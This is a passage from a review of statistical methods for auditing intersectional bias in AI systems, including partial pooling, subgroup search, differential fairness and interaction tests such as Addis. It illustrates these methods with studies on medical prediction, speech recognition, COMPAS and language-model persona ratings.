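A large proportional change in variance can also mislead. If 383 cells fit their additive predictions and one does not, the exception will barely change this figure. Evans and colleagues therefore advise researchers to examine the cell effects one by one, although a 2026 simulation found that MAIHDA can produce false alarms.

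### Early tests on automated decisions

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, used pooling to estimate differential fairness, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two cells' chances of the same outcome. Small cells can make this measure useless. In the earlier example of an unbiased model, about 435 cells had no subordinate characters by chance, so the largest ratio would be infinite.

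Their solution was a regression that predicts each cell's rate from its attributes but lets the estimated rate depart from that prediction when the data justify it. They tested it on the income and defendant datasets that Ferrara and colleagues also used. They computed the measure from samples 1% the size of each dataset and compared the results with a consensus of several methods on the full data.

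On the income data, estimates from raw counts differed from the consensus by 2.1 on the logarithmic scale, which means the ratio was off by a factor of about eight. The pooled estimates were off by 0.34, a factor of 1.4. On the defendants' data, pooling reduced the error only from 0.54 to 0.39, while a purely additive Bayesian model, which has no cell effects, reduced it to 0.21. When data is that scarce, estimating cell effects can make the results less accurate overall.

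The test was also easier than the problem pooling is meant to solve, because Foulds and colleagues merged groups with very few members before the analysis. They combined Native Americans with "other" in the income data, and both Asians and Native Americans with "other" in the defendants' data. They suggest that keeping the groups separate would probably have made pooling look better.

Merging small groups is a crude kind of pooling, since it gives everyone in the merged group the same estimate. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) describes an earlier study of a program that predicted COVID-19 risk, in which the researchers combined all patients who were neither white nor Black, including Asian and American Indian patients. They concluded that the figure for this mixed group had "little utility".

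Their newer method calculates a group's error rate from the overall error rate and the group's share of the relevant patients. It can estimate those shares partly from other patient records, even if the records contain no risk predictions or outcomes. It borrows less from those records when they do not match the main data. In simulations, the method produced estimates for every group, which the older approach sometimes could not do. It assumes that the measured patient characteristics account for any difference in underlying risk between groups, though the simulations suggested that the estimates hold up reasonably well when this assumption is false.

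### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of these methods in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Their method is a form of lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of its coefficients and sets many to exactly zero.

The lasso starts with the direct estimate for each cell and tries to predict it from a set of indicators, variables that are 1 when a description applies and 0 when it does not. One indicator marks each complete combination, such as Hispanic women over 80. Others mark each single attribute value, such as "Hispanic" or "female". The regression can also use other explanatory variables, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits in each cell. It then chooses the coefficients that minimise

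Σ (prediction − direct estimate)²/*V* + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients),

where the sum Σ runs over all cells and *V* is each cell's sampling variance. Dividing by *V* makes errors in large, well-measured cells count for more.

The penalty λ controls the amount of pooling. When λ is zero, the cell indicators reproduce the direct estimates, and when it is very large, every cell gets the same figure. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest.

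The Fay-Herriot model keeps the same fraction *g* of every gap in cells of the same size. If the other coefficients stay fixed, the lasso instead shrinks each of those gaps by the same amount and sets any gap smaller than that amount to zero. The amount is inversely proportional to the size of the cell, so a small cell gets its own estimate only if its gap is much larger than a large cell's would have to be.

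### The diabetes test

Herlihy and colleagues first tested the method on records of diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals. They trained a program on a quarter of the data to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They imagined a hospital that used the program to refer the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk for extra care.

The researchers treated the program's performance on the remaining 73,988 admissions as its true performance. They drew evaluation samples of 5,000 from these admissions and tried to estimate that performance for each of 32 groups, formed by combining four racial or ethnic categories, four age bands and two genders. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and eight had fewer than ten. One sample included 2,689 women, but only 620 of them were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic.

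The regression used 42 indicators: 32 for the cells, four for race or ethnicity, four for age and two for gender. It also used seven explanatory variables. The researchers repeated the test on 20 samples, with six measures of performance, and compared structured regression with direct estimates and three other methods:

- The James-Stein estimator, which grew out of Stein's result, moved every cell the same proportion of the way toward the overall average.
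- Empirical Bayes also moved cells toward an overall average, but moved small cells further, as in the Fay-Herriot model.
- Model-based metrics, an earlier Bayesian method, modelled the program's risk scores and calculated performance from them.

James-Stein, empirical Bayes and structured regression were all much more accurate than direct estimates and model-based metrics, especially in cells with 25 patients or fewer. The three performed about equally well, though structured regression tended to be best in small cells and empirical Bayes was marginally better in large ones. The case for pooling therefore does not depend on the lasso, since James-Stein and empirical Bayes are much simpler and achieved most of the same gain.

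The main practical advantage of structured regression is that it comes with a way to calculate confidence intervals. Its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than those of direct estimates. Model-based metrics had the narrowest intervals, but those intervals missed the true value too often.

A 20% reduction is useful but modest. An auditor using direct estimates could achieve the same reduction by collecting about 56% more data. Pooling improved the average accuracy of the estimates far more than it reduced the uncertainty about any particular cell.

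Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether the program's performance differed between groups at all. They found clear differences in how often it referred patients, even after accounting for clinical factors, but no detectable difference in how often it missed patients who later returned to hospital. The intervals for that second measure were so wide that the researchers treated the result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the program served every group equally.

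### The speech-recognition test

Their other test used 4,282 audio clips of Black and white men and women, transcribed by commercial systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Each clip had a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The two attributes, race and gender, produced only four groups. The systems made the most errors for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. Structured regression kept this order but moved its estimates for Black men and white women toward the average.

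The clips came from only 105 speakers. When the researchers treated every clip as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender, but when they first averaged the clips for each speaker, the additive model was enough. They concluded that the data supported separate effects of race and gender but did not establish an interaction. Someone auditing stories must likewise choose whether to treat each story or each prompt as the independent unit.

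Neither test involved a text or image generator. The diabetes test concerned access to care, and the speech test concerned how well a product works for different users. The results show that pooling can recover known error rates for small groups, but they don't show that it works for stereotyping or demeaning content.

### Pooling people's judgements of language models

HUMAINE, a project by the research-recruitment company Prolific, applies partial pooling to current language models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK each chatted with two anonymous models side by side. They chose the better one, or declared a tie, on overall quality and four narrower criteria. The study covered 28 models and recorded 119,890 judgements.

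The analysis gives each language model an overall skill score, then adjusts it for the age, ethnicity and politics of the person judging. It pulls these adjustments toward zero unless the data support them, then reweights the results to match census figures for the two countries.

Model rankings varied most with age. A model's rank in a given age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

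The analysis cannot show whether any combination of these attributes matters in its own right. For each language model, the formula is

adjustment for a person = age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment.

The formula has no term for combinations of groups. If older Black Republicans disliked a model for reasons that other older people, other Black people and other Republicans did not share, the formula could not represent that. The 22 demographic groups in the study are also single categories within each country, such as Hispanic Americans or Labour voters, and none is defined by gender.

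Adding a Fay-Herriot-style effect for each combination of age, ethnicity and politics would fill this gap. There are 36 such combinations in the US and 60 in the UK. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each language model would have appeared in about 18 per combination. That is too few for reliable direct estimates, but statisticians developed partial pooling for this sort of data. Petrova and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could try this approach.

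HUMAINE also measures which models people prefer, not how the models depict people. Its closest criterion to representational harm was "Trust, Ethics & Safety", on which 65% of comparisons were ties. Petrova and colleagues suggest that conversations on topics users choose seldom reveal differences between models on this criterion, and that researchers need more specialised scenarios to test for them.

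### Use on representational harm so far

Partial pooling does not yet seem to be established in audits of how generative models depict people. Researchers have applied it to language models mostly to study user satisfaction and preference. The closest example in an audit of depiction is Guilbeault and colleagues' analysis of résumé scores, which borrowed information across ages but did not allow for an age group that departed from the trend.

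Fitting the main effects model poses no technical obstacle when a program can count the outcome, such as a subordinate role. An auditor can reduce the data to one row per cell, with the number of stories and the number of subordinate characters, and fit the model to those rows. Evans and colleagues point out that, when all the explanatory variables describe cells, this gives the same estimates as analyzing every individual record. In the running example, 20,736 stories would become 2,592 rows.

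However, pooling helps least with outcomes of this kind, because auditors can easily generate more stories. It helps more when the audit depends on scarce human raters. But if the group's own ratings had a weight of 0.11, 89% of the pooled figure would come from a prediction based largely on other people's judgements.

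## The view that an audit should search for the worst-treated group

Direct and pooled estimates both start with a list of cells the auditor draws up. Supporters of searching object that the auditor has to guess which attributes should define the cells, and a wrong guess can hide the worst-treated group. They would have a program search a very large set of possible groups and report the one with the largest disparity.

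### Fair averages, unfair combinations

The earlier table of subordinate characters showed that equal averages by race and by gender can hide differences between groups defined by both. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the most extreme case, a program that approves only Black men and white women. If the population has equal numbers of all four groups, the program approves half of each race and half of each gender, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

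An audit that checks every pair of attributes can still miss differences between groups. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of stories about eight groups, formed by two races, two genders and two age bands, and makes 40% of characters subordinate in four of the groups and 20% in the other four. If each combination of race and gender has one age band at 40% and the other at 20%, and the same pattern holds for the other pairs of attributes, every cell in every two-way table is 30%, and the difference appears only in the full three-way table.

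These examples are contrived, but milder versions occur in real data. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) reports tests on four datasets in which programs made fair on single attributes were still substantially unfair to people with some combinations of those attributes.

### The subgroup audit

The audit that Kearns and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses the attributes and a family of groups, such as every group that a combination of attribute values can define. A group may leave some attributes open, so "women" and "older women" both belong to the family.
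2. For each group, the audit measures the disparity, which is the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate.
3. It multiplies the disparity by the group's share of the population.
4. If no product exceeds a tolerance γ, the audit declares the program fair. Otherwise it reports a group whose product is too large.

In the running example, the overall subordinate rate is 20% and the tolerance is 0.01. A group with a fifth of the characters and a subordinate rate of 26% fails, because 0.2 × 0.06 is 0.012. A group with 0.5% of the characters passes even if the model makes every one of them subordinate, because 0.005 × 0.8 is 0.004.

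The six attributes behind the earlier grid of 2,592 cells define about 14,000 groups of this kind, which a computer can check one by one. Dozens of attributes define too many groups to check this way, so Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. If a model treats some group differently, knowing who belongs to that group helps predict the outcome. The auditor therefore trains a second program to predict outcomes from the attributes alone, and suspects that the group it singles out is treated differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that no fast method is likely to work in every case, but standard prediction methods often do well in practice. They used linear regression to search groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on crime.

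An audit that searches for the worst-treated group needs to limit which groups it considers. Otherwise, a group could be defined as everyone the program got wrong, and any program that makes mistakes would count as unfair. Considering only groups defined by simple rules about people's attributes prevents this.

### The dispute over small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues object to the third step, because multiplying by population share lowers the standard for small groups. If one group is a tenth the size of another, the audit allows a disparity ten times as large. No disparity can exceed 1, so with a tolerance of 0.01, the audit can never flag a disparity for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population.

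They add that the rule discourages data collection. Suppose a program is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its product is 0.007 and the program passes. If the auditor collects enough data on the group to raise its share to 20%, and both accuracy figures stay the same, the product rises to 0.14 and the program fails, even though it is no less fair than before.

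Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting on statistical grounds. A cell with *n* of an audit's *N* stories has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which grows as the cell shrinks. Multiplying by the cell's share, *n*/*N*, gives

√(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*))/*N*,

which falls as the cell shrinks. In the earlier grid, where each cell had eight of 20,736 stories, the standard error was 14 percentage points, but the weighted error is about 0.005 points. Chance results in tiny cells therefore can't set off the alarm. The weighting also keeps the amount of data manageable. With *d* yes-or-no attributes, the sample needed to estimate every weighted disparity grows in proportion to *d*, although the number of groups grows as 2ᵈ.

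This explains why an audit may be unable to judge a group with few outputs, but it doesn't justify calling the model fair to that group. The weight depends on the group's share of the outputs, while the uncertainty depends on how many outputs the group has. In an audit of five million stories, a group with 0.5% of them would have 25,000, enough to measure its rate to within about half a percentage point. But with a tolerance of 0.01, the audit still could not find the model unfair to that group, however badly the model treated it.

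Lowering the tolerance enough to catch a 10-point disparity in that group would make the test too strict for large groups. The tolerance would have to be 0.0005, and a group with half the stories would then fail over a disparity of 0.1 points. Himmelreich and colleagues instead propose tests that apply the same standard to every group, including one in which the auditor presumes a model is unfair until there is evidence that it is fair.

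### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, make a similar criticism. On the standard income dataset, they found that the weighted disparity tended to rise with the size of the group, so small minorities were unlikely to determine the result. Their alternative is differential fairness, the ratio measure from their work on pooling, which ignores the size of a group. A model has differential fairness ε if, for every outcome and every two cells *i* and *j*,

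e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | cell *i*) / P(outcome | cell *j*) ≤ e^ε.

If the model makes 40% of characters subordinate in one cell and 20% in another, the ratio is 2 and ε is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An ε of zero means all cells have the same rates. The measure extends the 80% rule in US employment regulations, under which a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes is evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of an advantaged group's. That threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

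A limit on the rates for the cells also applies to every larger group made up of those cells. The rate for women, for example, is a weighted average of the rates for the cells that contain women, so it can't fall outside the range of those rates. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, prove that this also holds when the auditor compares error rates instead of outcomes.

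The weighted measure and differential fairness can give very different impressions of the same model. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) applied both to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered multiple-choice questions about two people, such as which of them stole something. Some questions combined race with gender and others combined race with social class, and only half came with enough information to answer.

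Across the resulting 24 tests, the weighted measure was at most 0.03. Differential fairness was infinite in 13 of them, because at least one cell had no favourable answers while another had some. In one test of Llama 3, the weighted measure was 0.02 but ε was 2.37, so one cell's rate of some outcome was more than ten times another's. The low weighted scores are therefore poor evidence of equal treatment, but an infinite score may only mean that a cell had too few informative answers.

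### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

A search for the largest disparity tends to pick cells where chance has exaggerated it. In the earlier example of an unbiased model, the highest measured rate among the 2,592 cells will most likely be 75%, and the lowest will be zero. The measured gap would then be 75 points, although the true gap is zero. If the auditor divided the same 20,736 stories among four cells, the measured gap would typically be about one point.

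Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this affects all the common summaries of disparity, including the largest ratio, the largest difference and the largest deviation from the average. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model discriminates more by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

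The bootstrap, a common way of calculating uncertainty, adds a second round of sampling error to the first because it resamples the data many times and recalculates the measure each time. Lum and colleagues simulated 1,000 audits of a program that performed equally well for 100 groups. The ordinary 95% intervals for the variance between groups never included the correct value, zero.

To correct this, they measure the variance between groups and subtract the part that sampling error explains, much as the Fay-Herriot model does when it estimates *A*. A second correction removes the error that the bootstrap adds, and the resulting intervals contained the true value in 99.7% of the same simulations. In the income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a program's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The variance measures how much the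 cells differ but does not identify which cell fares worst.

Morina and colleagues keep the largest ratio but smooth the rates, in effect adding a few imaginary results to every cell. If the auditor adds one subordinate character and four others, the rate in a cell with no subordinate characters out of eight becomes 1/13, and the rate in a cell with six out of eight becomes 7/13. The ratio between them falls from infinity to 7, but the true ratio in the example is 1, so smoothing alone is not enough.

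### Conditional Bias Scan

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2026) addresses the problem of chance finds. Its method, Conditional Bias Scan, audits programs that predict a yes-or-no outcome. The auditor chooses a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a kind of error. The scan then compares members of that class with similar people outside it and looks for the subgroup of the class with the strongest evidence of bias.

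The method first estimates the result each member of the class would have had if membership made no difference. It bases this estimate on the results of non-members, giving more weight to those who resemble members. It then scores each subgroup by how much better a shift in that subgroup's odds fits the data than no shift does. The score rises with the size of the disparity and the number of people in the subgroup.

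In the running example, where the expected rate is 20%, a group with four subordinate characters in eight stories would score 1.8. A group with eight in eight would score 12.9, and one with 80 in 200 would score 20.9. A small group can therefore have the highest score, but only if its disparity is extreme.

The search covers far more than single cells, because a subgroup can include any set of values for each attribute, such as three of nine ethnic backgrounds. The six attributes in the earlier grid would allow almost 400 million such subgroups. The scan starts from a random subgroup and improves it one attribute at a time, using a mathematical shortcut to find the best set of values for each attribute without trying them all. The scan repeats this from many starting points, and an optional penalty favours subgroups with simpler descriptions.

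The scan uses a permutation test to guard against chance findings. The test compares the highest score with the highest scores that the same search produces when there is no bias. In the example of an unbiased model, a cell with a measured rate of 75% would not be flagged, because most searches of such data would find something similar. The test therefore accounts for the number of subgroups searched, without a separate correction for each one.

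In the 2023 version of the paper, Boxer and colleagues added artificial bias to random subgroups in 100 simulated datasets. Their scan located the affected people more accurately than two other methods, one of them based on Kearns and colleagues' audit. The test somewhat favored the scan, because the researchers added the bias in the form that the scan is designed to detect.

They then applied it to COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, they found the strongest evidence of racial bias against Black men. COMPAS had wrongly labelled 44% of them high-risk, compared with 19% of other men. The figure was 42% for all Black defendants and 20% for everyone else, so narrowing the group to men increased the gap only from 22 to 25 percentage points.

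The age results show more clearly what a search can add. COMPAS scores were about equally accurate for older and younger defendants overall. But men aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and risk scores. Few auditors would have listed that group in advance. The scan singled out a different group, defendants under 25 arrested for felonies, when it looked at false alarms among people who did not reoffend.

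### From decisions to stories and images

Measures based on error rates work for COMPAS, whose predictions turn out to be right or wrong, but not for generated text or images, because something like a story about a nurse has no correct answer. Auditors can still use measures that compare how often something happens, once they have coded each output as a yes or a no. Even for multiple-choice questions, Boufaied and colleagues first had to define a favourable answer as not choosing the stereotyped person when the question implied wrongdoing, and choosing that person when it didn't.

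A search will also find flaws in the coding. If a coder tends to misread stories about one group as showing a subordinate character, that group may appear to be the worst treated even though the model treats it fairly.

Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, compare generated images with a reference population instead of a correct answer. The auditor identifies the attributes of the people in images of, say, a "CEO", compares each group's share of the images with its share of the reference population, and reports the largest gap. The reference population might contain equal numbers of every group or match census figures, and the choice between them is a judgement about what the model ought to show.

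An auditor may be unable to search every group. One set of 27 attributes defines more than seven billion groups, and measuring them all would take roughly as many images as there are people on Earth. Jung and colleagues therefore let the auditor restrict the search to simpler rules, such as combinations of two or three attributes. Small groups also remain at a disadvantage because the search compares shares. If a group makes up 0.1% of the reference data and never appears in the images, the gap is only 0.1 percentage points.

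When auditing generated text, the auditor can name the group in the prompt and so control the group's share of the data. If all 2,592 cells receive equal numbers of stories, each makes up 0.04% of the data, and no single cell can fail Kearns and colleagues' audit at a tolerance of 0.01. The auditor would have to drop the weighting by group share or base it on an outside population.

Conditional Bias Scan is easier to adapt when the prompt names the group, because the auditor can measure the expected rate instead of modelling it. To do this, the auditor uses counterfactual prompts, which are copies of a prompt that differ only in their identity labels. The permutation test should then swap labels between copies of the same prompt, since stories from one prompt resemble each other. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and Shukla (2026) instead test subgroups against an additive prediction.

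With a generative model, the auditor can also check a suspect group on new stories, which removes the exaggeration introduced by the search. In the example of the unbiased model, roughly 146 cells would have a measured rate of at least 50%. Writing 200 new stories for each would take 29,200 stories, and the measured rates of nearly all those cells would fall to around 20%. But with eight stories per cell in the first round, a cell with a true rate of 40% would have only a 41% chance of reaching the second round.

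## The view that a compounded harm must exceed the sum of its parts

A search can find a group that a model treats badly without showing whether the harm comes from the combination of attributes or from each attribute separately. Suppose a model portrays 20% of white men as subordinate, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and 40% of Black women. Black women fare worst, but a 10-point bias against women and a 10-point bias against Black people would together produce exactly that rate. Some researchers reserve the term "intersectional bias" for an interaction, which is a gap between a group's true rate and the rate predicted by adding the separate biases, so they would not use the term here.

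Their main argument is that an audit should isolate the interaction because it shows which combinations need a remedy of their own. If two biases only add up, a developer who removes both leaves all four groups with the same rate, so Black women need no separate fix. If there is also an interaction, it remains after both are removed. In the earlier table of invented figures, Black women and white men fared worst but the averages by race and by gender were equal, so a developer working on one attribute at a time would have found nothing to fix.

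Supporters also cite Crenshaw, but only one of the four kinds of discrimination she described matches an interaction. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) contrasts this interactive idea of intersectionality with an additive one, in which disadvantages accumulate, and notes that most AI research is closer to the additive one.

### Worse than each part, but no worse than the sum

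Rahul and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that estimates people's anxiety and depression. The model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man. If the two effects add, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man. On a graph with one axis for each score, she lies √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from him.

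Many audits of language models count a combination as intersectional if it lies farther from a reference group than either attribute does alone. That rule flags the Muslim woman, because her distance is 5 and the distances for the separate attributes are 3 and 4. But adding the two separate effects as vectors gives exactly her position, so there is no interaction.

This is not a rare accident. Let **u** and **v** be the shifts linked to the two attributes, with **u** at least as long as **v**. If the shifts simply add, then

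|**u** + **v**|² − |**u**|² = |**v**|² + 2(**u** · **v**).

The rule flags the combination whenever the right-hand side is positive, which it is unless the two shifts point strongly against each other. If the shifts have equal length, the rule flags the combination at any angle below 120°. Biases that affect unrelated traits are at 90° to each other, so the rule always flags their combination.

The rule can also miss a real interaction. Suppose the Muslim label instead lowers the anxiety score by 4 points. The additive prediction for a Muslim woman is then 1 point below the Hindu man's score. If an interaction lowers her score by another 1.5 points, she is 2.5 points below him. That gap is smaller than the 4 points for the Muslim label alone, so the rule does not detect the interaction.

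The significance tests that usually accompany the rule don't solve the problem, because they only test whether identity has any effect. Two ordinary biases that add together will easily produce a significant result.

### How Addis isolates the interaction

Rahul and colleagues propose a method called Addis, which tests every pair of attribute values in five steps:

1. It fits an additive regression to everyone's scores, with a coefficient for each attribute value and none for combinations. The regression includes every attribute, so a cell that happens to contain many poor people won't show a false interaction just because the model rates poor people differently.
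2. It subtracts each person's predicted scores from the actual ones, which leaves a set of residuals. It then averages the residuals in each cell. The length of that average is the cell's distance from its additive prediction, and for the Muslim woman in the example it is zero.
3. It creates 2,000 artificial datasets to learn how large these distances become by chance. Each keeps the predictions but flips the signs of a random selection of people's residuals. An interaction pushes the residuals in a cell the same way, so the flips cancel it. The main effects and the amount of noise stay the same.
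4. It standardises the distances, because small cells stray farther by chance. From each cell's distance it subtracts that cell's average across the real and artificial datasets, and it divides the result by the standard deviation.
5. It records the largest standardised distance in each artificial dataset, and flags a real cell only if its distance exceeds 95% of those maxima.

The maximum rule is meant to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, no matter how many cells the auditor tests. Conditional Bias Scan uses its permutation test in much the same way.

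### Tests with a known answer

With real data, nobody knows which flags are false. Rahul and colleagues therefore built 150 datasets, each with 738 cells, from the answers of three language models. They kept each attribute's own effect but removed every interaction, so any flag was false. The common rule, with a test that shuffles identity labels, flagged an average of 66.1 cells per dataset and at least one in every dataset. Addis flagged an average of 0.09 cells per dataset and at least one in 8.7% of the datasets, somewhat above its 5% target.

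They then planted interactions of known size. Addis detected 84% of them. The common rule detected 32%, even after the researchers switched it to the sign-flipping significance test, which removed nearly all its false alarms. It mostly missed interactions that moved a group at right angles to the sum of the separate effects. It detected one fairly large interaction of that kind 35% of the time, compared with 97% for Addis.

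This comparison somewhat favours Addis, because the planted pattern copied interactions that Addis had already found in real answers. Addis did less well when an interaction affected only one questionnaire item, finding 53% of such cases. A regression that tests each item separately found 97%, though nearly half of its flags were false.

All these figures come from continuous scores, but the models answer in whole numbers, and rounding can create interactions by itself. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2 with neither label, each of two labels adds 0.2, and any rating above 2.5 becomes a 3. With either label alone the rating is 2.4, which rounds to 2. With both it is 2.6, which rounds to 3. Only the combination changes the answer, even though the underlying effects are additive.

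On rounded data with no planted interactions, Addis raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets. That figure excludes flags in the cells where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction, about three per dataset. The rate rises to 40% if those flags count as false, as the researchers' preregistered plan required. Other published methods raised false alarms in at least 73% of datasets. The highest rate was 96.7%, for MAIHDA, the epidemiologists' pooling model, on the datasets where the researchers ran it.

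HInter, an existing tool for testing language models, reports hidden bias when swapping two identity words changes an answer but swapping either one alone does not. Rounding produces this pattern, and HInter flagged nearly every item in simulated data where the effects of the two words simply add.

### Ten thousand Indian personas

For the audit, Rahul and colleagues created IndiPersona, a set of 10,000 fictional Indians. Each person appears in one of 50 everyday scenes, such as waiting for a ferry, and the description includes their gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Language models then rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression, such as "This person is the life of the party".

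The researchers assigned most attributes independently, so that combinations rare in the population would not be scarce among the personas. The results therefore show how models respond to labels, not how bias is distributed across India's population. The researchers tested the 738 pairs of attribute values that at least 50 personas shared.

Across 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, Addis flagged an average of 22 pairs, or 3.0%, when the researchers summarised the answers as nine trait scores. It flagged 7.5% when they used individual items. The common rule flagged 52 pairs on the trait scores, and Addis also flagged only about nine of these. Most differences between groups were therefore close to additive, as in the health studies that used MAIHDA.

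The interactions were concentrated in pairs that combined a gender identity with a sexual orientation. These 12 pairs made up less than 2% of the tests but a third of the flags. Most models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than the two labels predicted. The differences were small. In a typical model, the anxiety score was 0.28 points lower on a scale from 0 to 21.

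A flag does not always identify the group that a model treats unusually. Suppose the four groups are of equal size, and a model portrays 40% of Black women and 20% of everyone else as subordinate. The overall rate is 25%, and the main effects for women and for Black people are 5 points each. The additive prediction for Black women is therefore 35%, and their interaction is only 5 points, because the regression attributes most of their disadvantage to women and Black people in general. Black men and white women are 5 points below their predictions and white men are 5 points above, although the model treats all three groups alike.

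When Rahul and colleagues added a separate term for queer transgender people to the audit's regression, the interaction for queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models that had shown it.

### What counterfactual prompts added

The main dataset had too few personas to test 47 combinations of caste and class. The researchers therefore used counterfactual prompts for one important case. They made four versions of the same persona: a rich Brahmin, a rich Dalit, a poor Brahmin and a poor Dalit. Brahmins have historically held positions of authority in the caste system, while Dalits were confined to stigmatised work. The interaction is

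score with both changes − score with the first − score with the second + score with neither.

For Black women in the example, this gives 40 − 20 − 20 + 20 = 20 points, which is their whole disadvantage. In a balanced two-by-two table, this figure is always four times the gap that the additive regression finds, so auditors need to say which of the two they are reporting.

In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction between caste and class was larger than a reference interaction between small changes to age and class, which the researchers did not expect to interact. Models typically rated poor Dalits as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than expected from the two labels separately. In the main dataset, by contrast, no combination involving caste showed an interaction on the trait scores in more than four models.

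Rahul and colleagues also reworded every prompt in two ways. The main interactions between gender identity and sexual orientation persisted in most models, but the lower anxiety for queer transgender people persisted in only a few. About half of all flagged pairs were significant again in a new sample of personas. The researchers conclude that auditors should not use a single wording to claim that two biases reinforce each other or cancel out. The evidence for which labels interact is much stronger than the evidence for the direction of the interaction.

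### Studies that report compounding

Two recent audits conclude that harms compound by more than addition, but neither compares the combined harm with the sum of its parts.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models simplify science and mathematics explanations for some students. They combined seven attributes for American students and eight for Indian students, including caste, income, disability and language of schooling. They sampled 100 profiles per country and measured the explanations with readability formulas that give a US school grade.

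In one example, Qwen 2.5 explained a circuit problem at grade 18.7 to a high-income student at an elite Indian college. It explained the same problem at grade 8.4 to a disabled, low-income student from one of India's officially listed tribes. Neither profile included any information about the student's ability. Overall, the gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grades.

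Gupta and colleagues call the compounding non-additive because the combined gap is larger than any single attribute predicts, but additive effects would also produce a larger gap. Four separate penalties of 0.6 grades would add up to 2.4. When they introduced attributes one at a time, the variance in reading level rose from 3.77 to 5.31. Additive effects can explain this rise too, because each independent attribute that has an effect adds its own variance.

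If the effects of caste and disability simply added together, disability would lower the reading level by the same amount in every official caste category.

| Official category | Drop in reading level linked to disability |
|---|---|
| Scheduled Tribes | 1.06 grades |
| General | 0.74 grades |
| Other Backward Classes | 0.68 grades |
| Scheduled Castes | 0.54 grades |

The drop for Scheduled Tribes suggests a harmful interaction. But the smallest drop is for Scheduled Castes, the category that covers most Dalits, so disadvantages do not simply reinforce each other here. The sample also had only 20 Scheduled Tribe profiles, which differed in income, college and other attributes. An additive regression with all eight attributes would be a better test.

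Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about a job candidate. The 47 candidate profiles combined disability with gender, nationality and caste. The researchers defined eight harms and labelled 165 conversations by hand. They checked GPT-5's labels against their own, then used GPT-5 to label the rest.

At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% when the profile gave no identity. Four widely used toxicity detectors flagged nothing. The analysis of combinations covers three harms: treating candidates as tokens of diversity, as inspirations, and as having extraordinary abilities because of who they are. These rose by between 10% and 51% when a disabled candidate also had a marginalised gender or caste, but by only 6% when the added identities were dominant.

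Phutane and colleagues take this as evidence that the harms are "not simply additive". Their comparison groups were candidates with no stated identity and candidates with only a disability. No profile described a woman or a Dalit without a disability, so the study cannot show how much gender or caste would add on its own. It therefore cannot establish that either interacts with disability.

The design does allow a narrower test of whether gender and caste interact among disabled candidates, because it includes profiles with a marginalised gender, a marginalised caste, both, and neither. Phutane and colleagues report that tokenism and claims of extraordinary ability rose by an average of 21% with a marginalised gender and by another 25% with a marginalised caste. Separate effects of gender and caste, added together, could produce the same result.

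Rahul and colleagues tried both kinds of comparison on their datasets without interactions. One measured each group's distance from the most privileged group, as in *Compounding Disadvantage*. The other checked whether adding a second attribute changed the answers more than the first alone, as in *ABLEIST*. Both falsely indicated interactions in every dataset. The two audits may still have found real interactions, but their comparisons would have produced much the same results without any.

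### Legal categories and fairness measures

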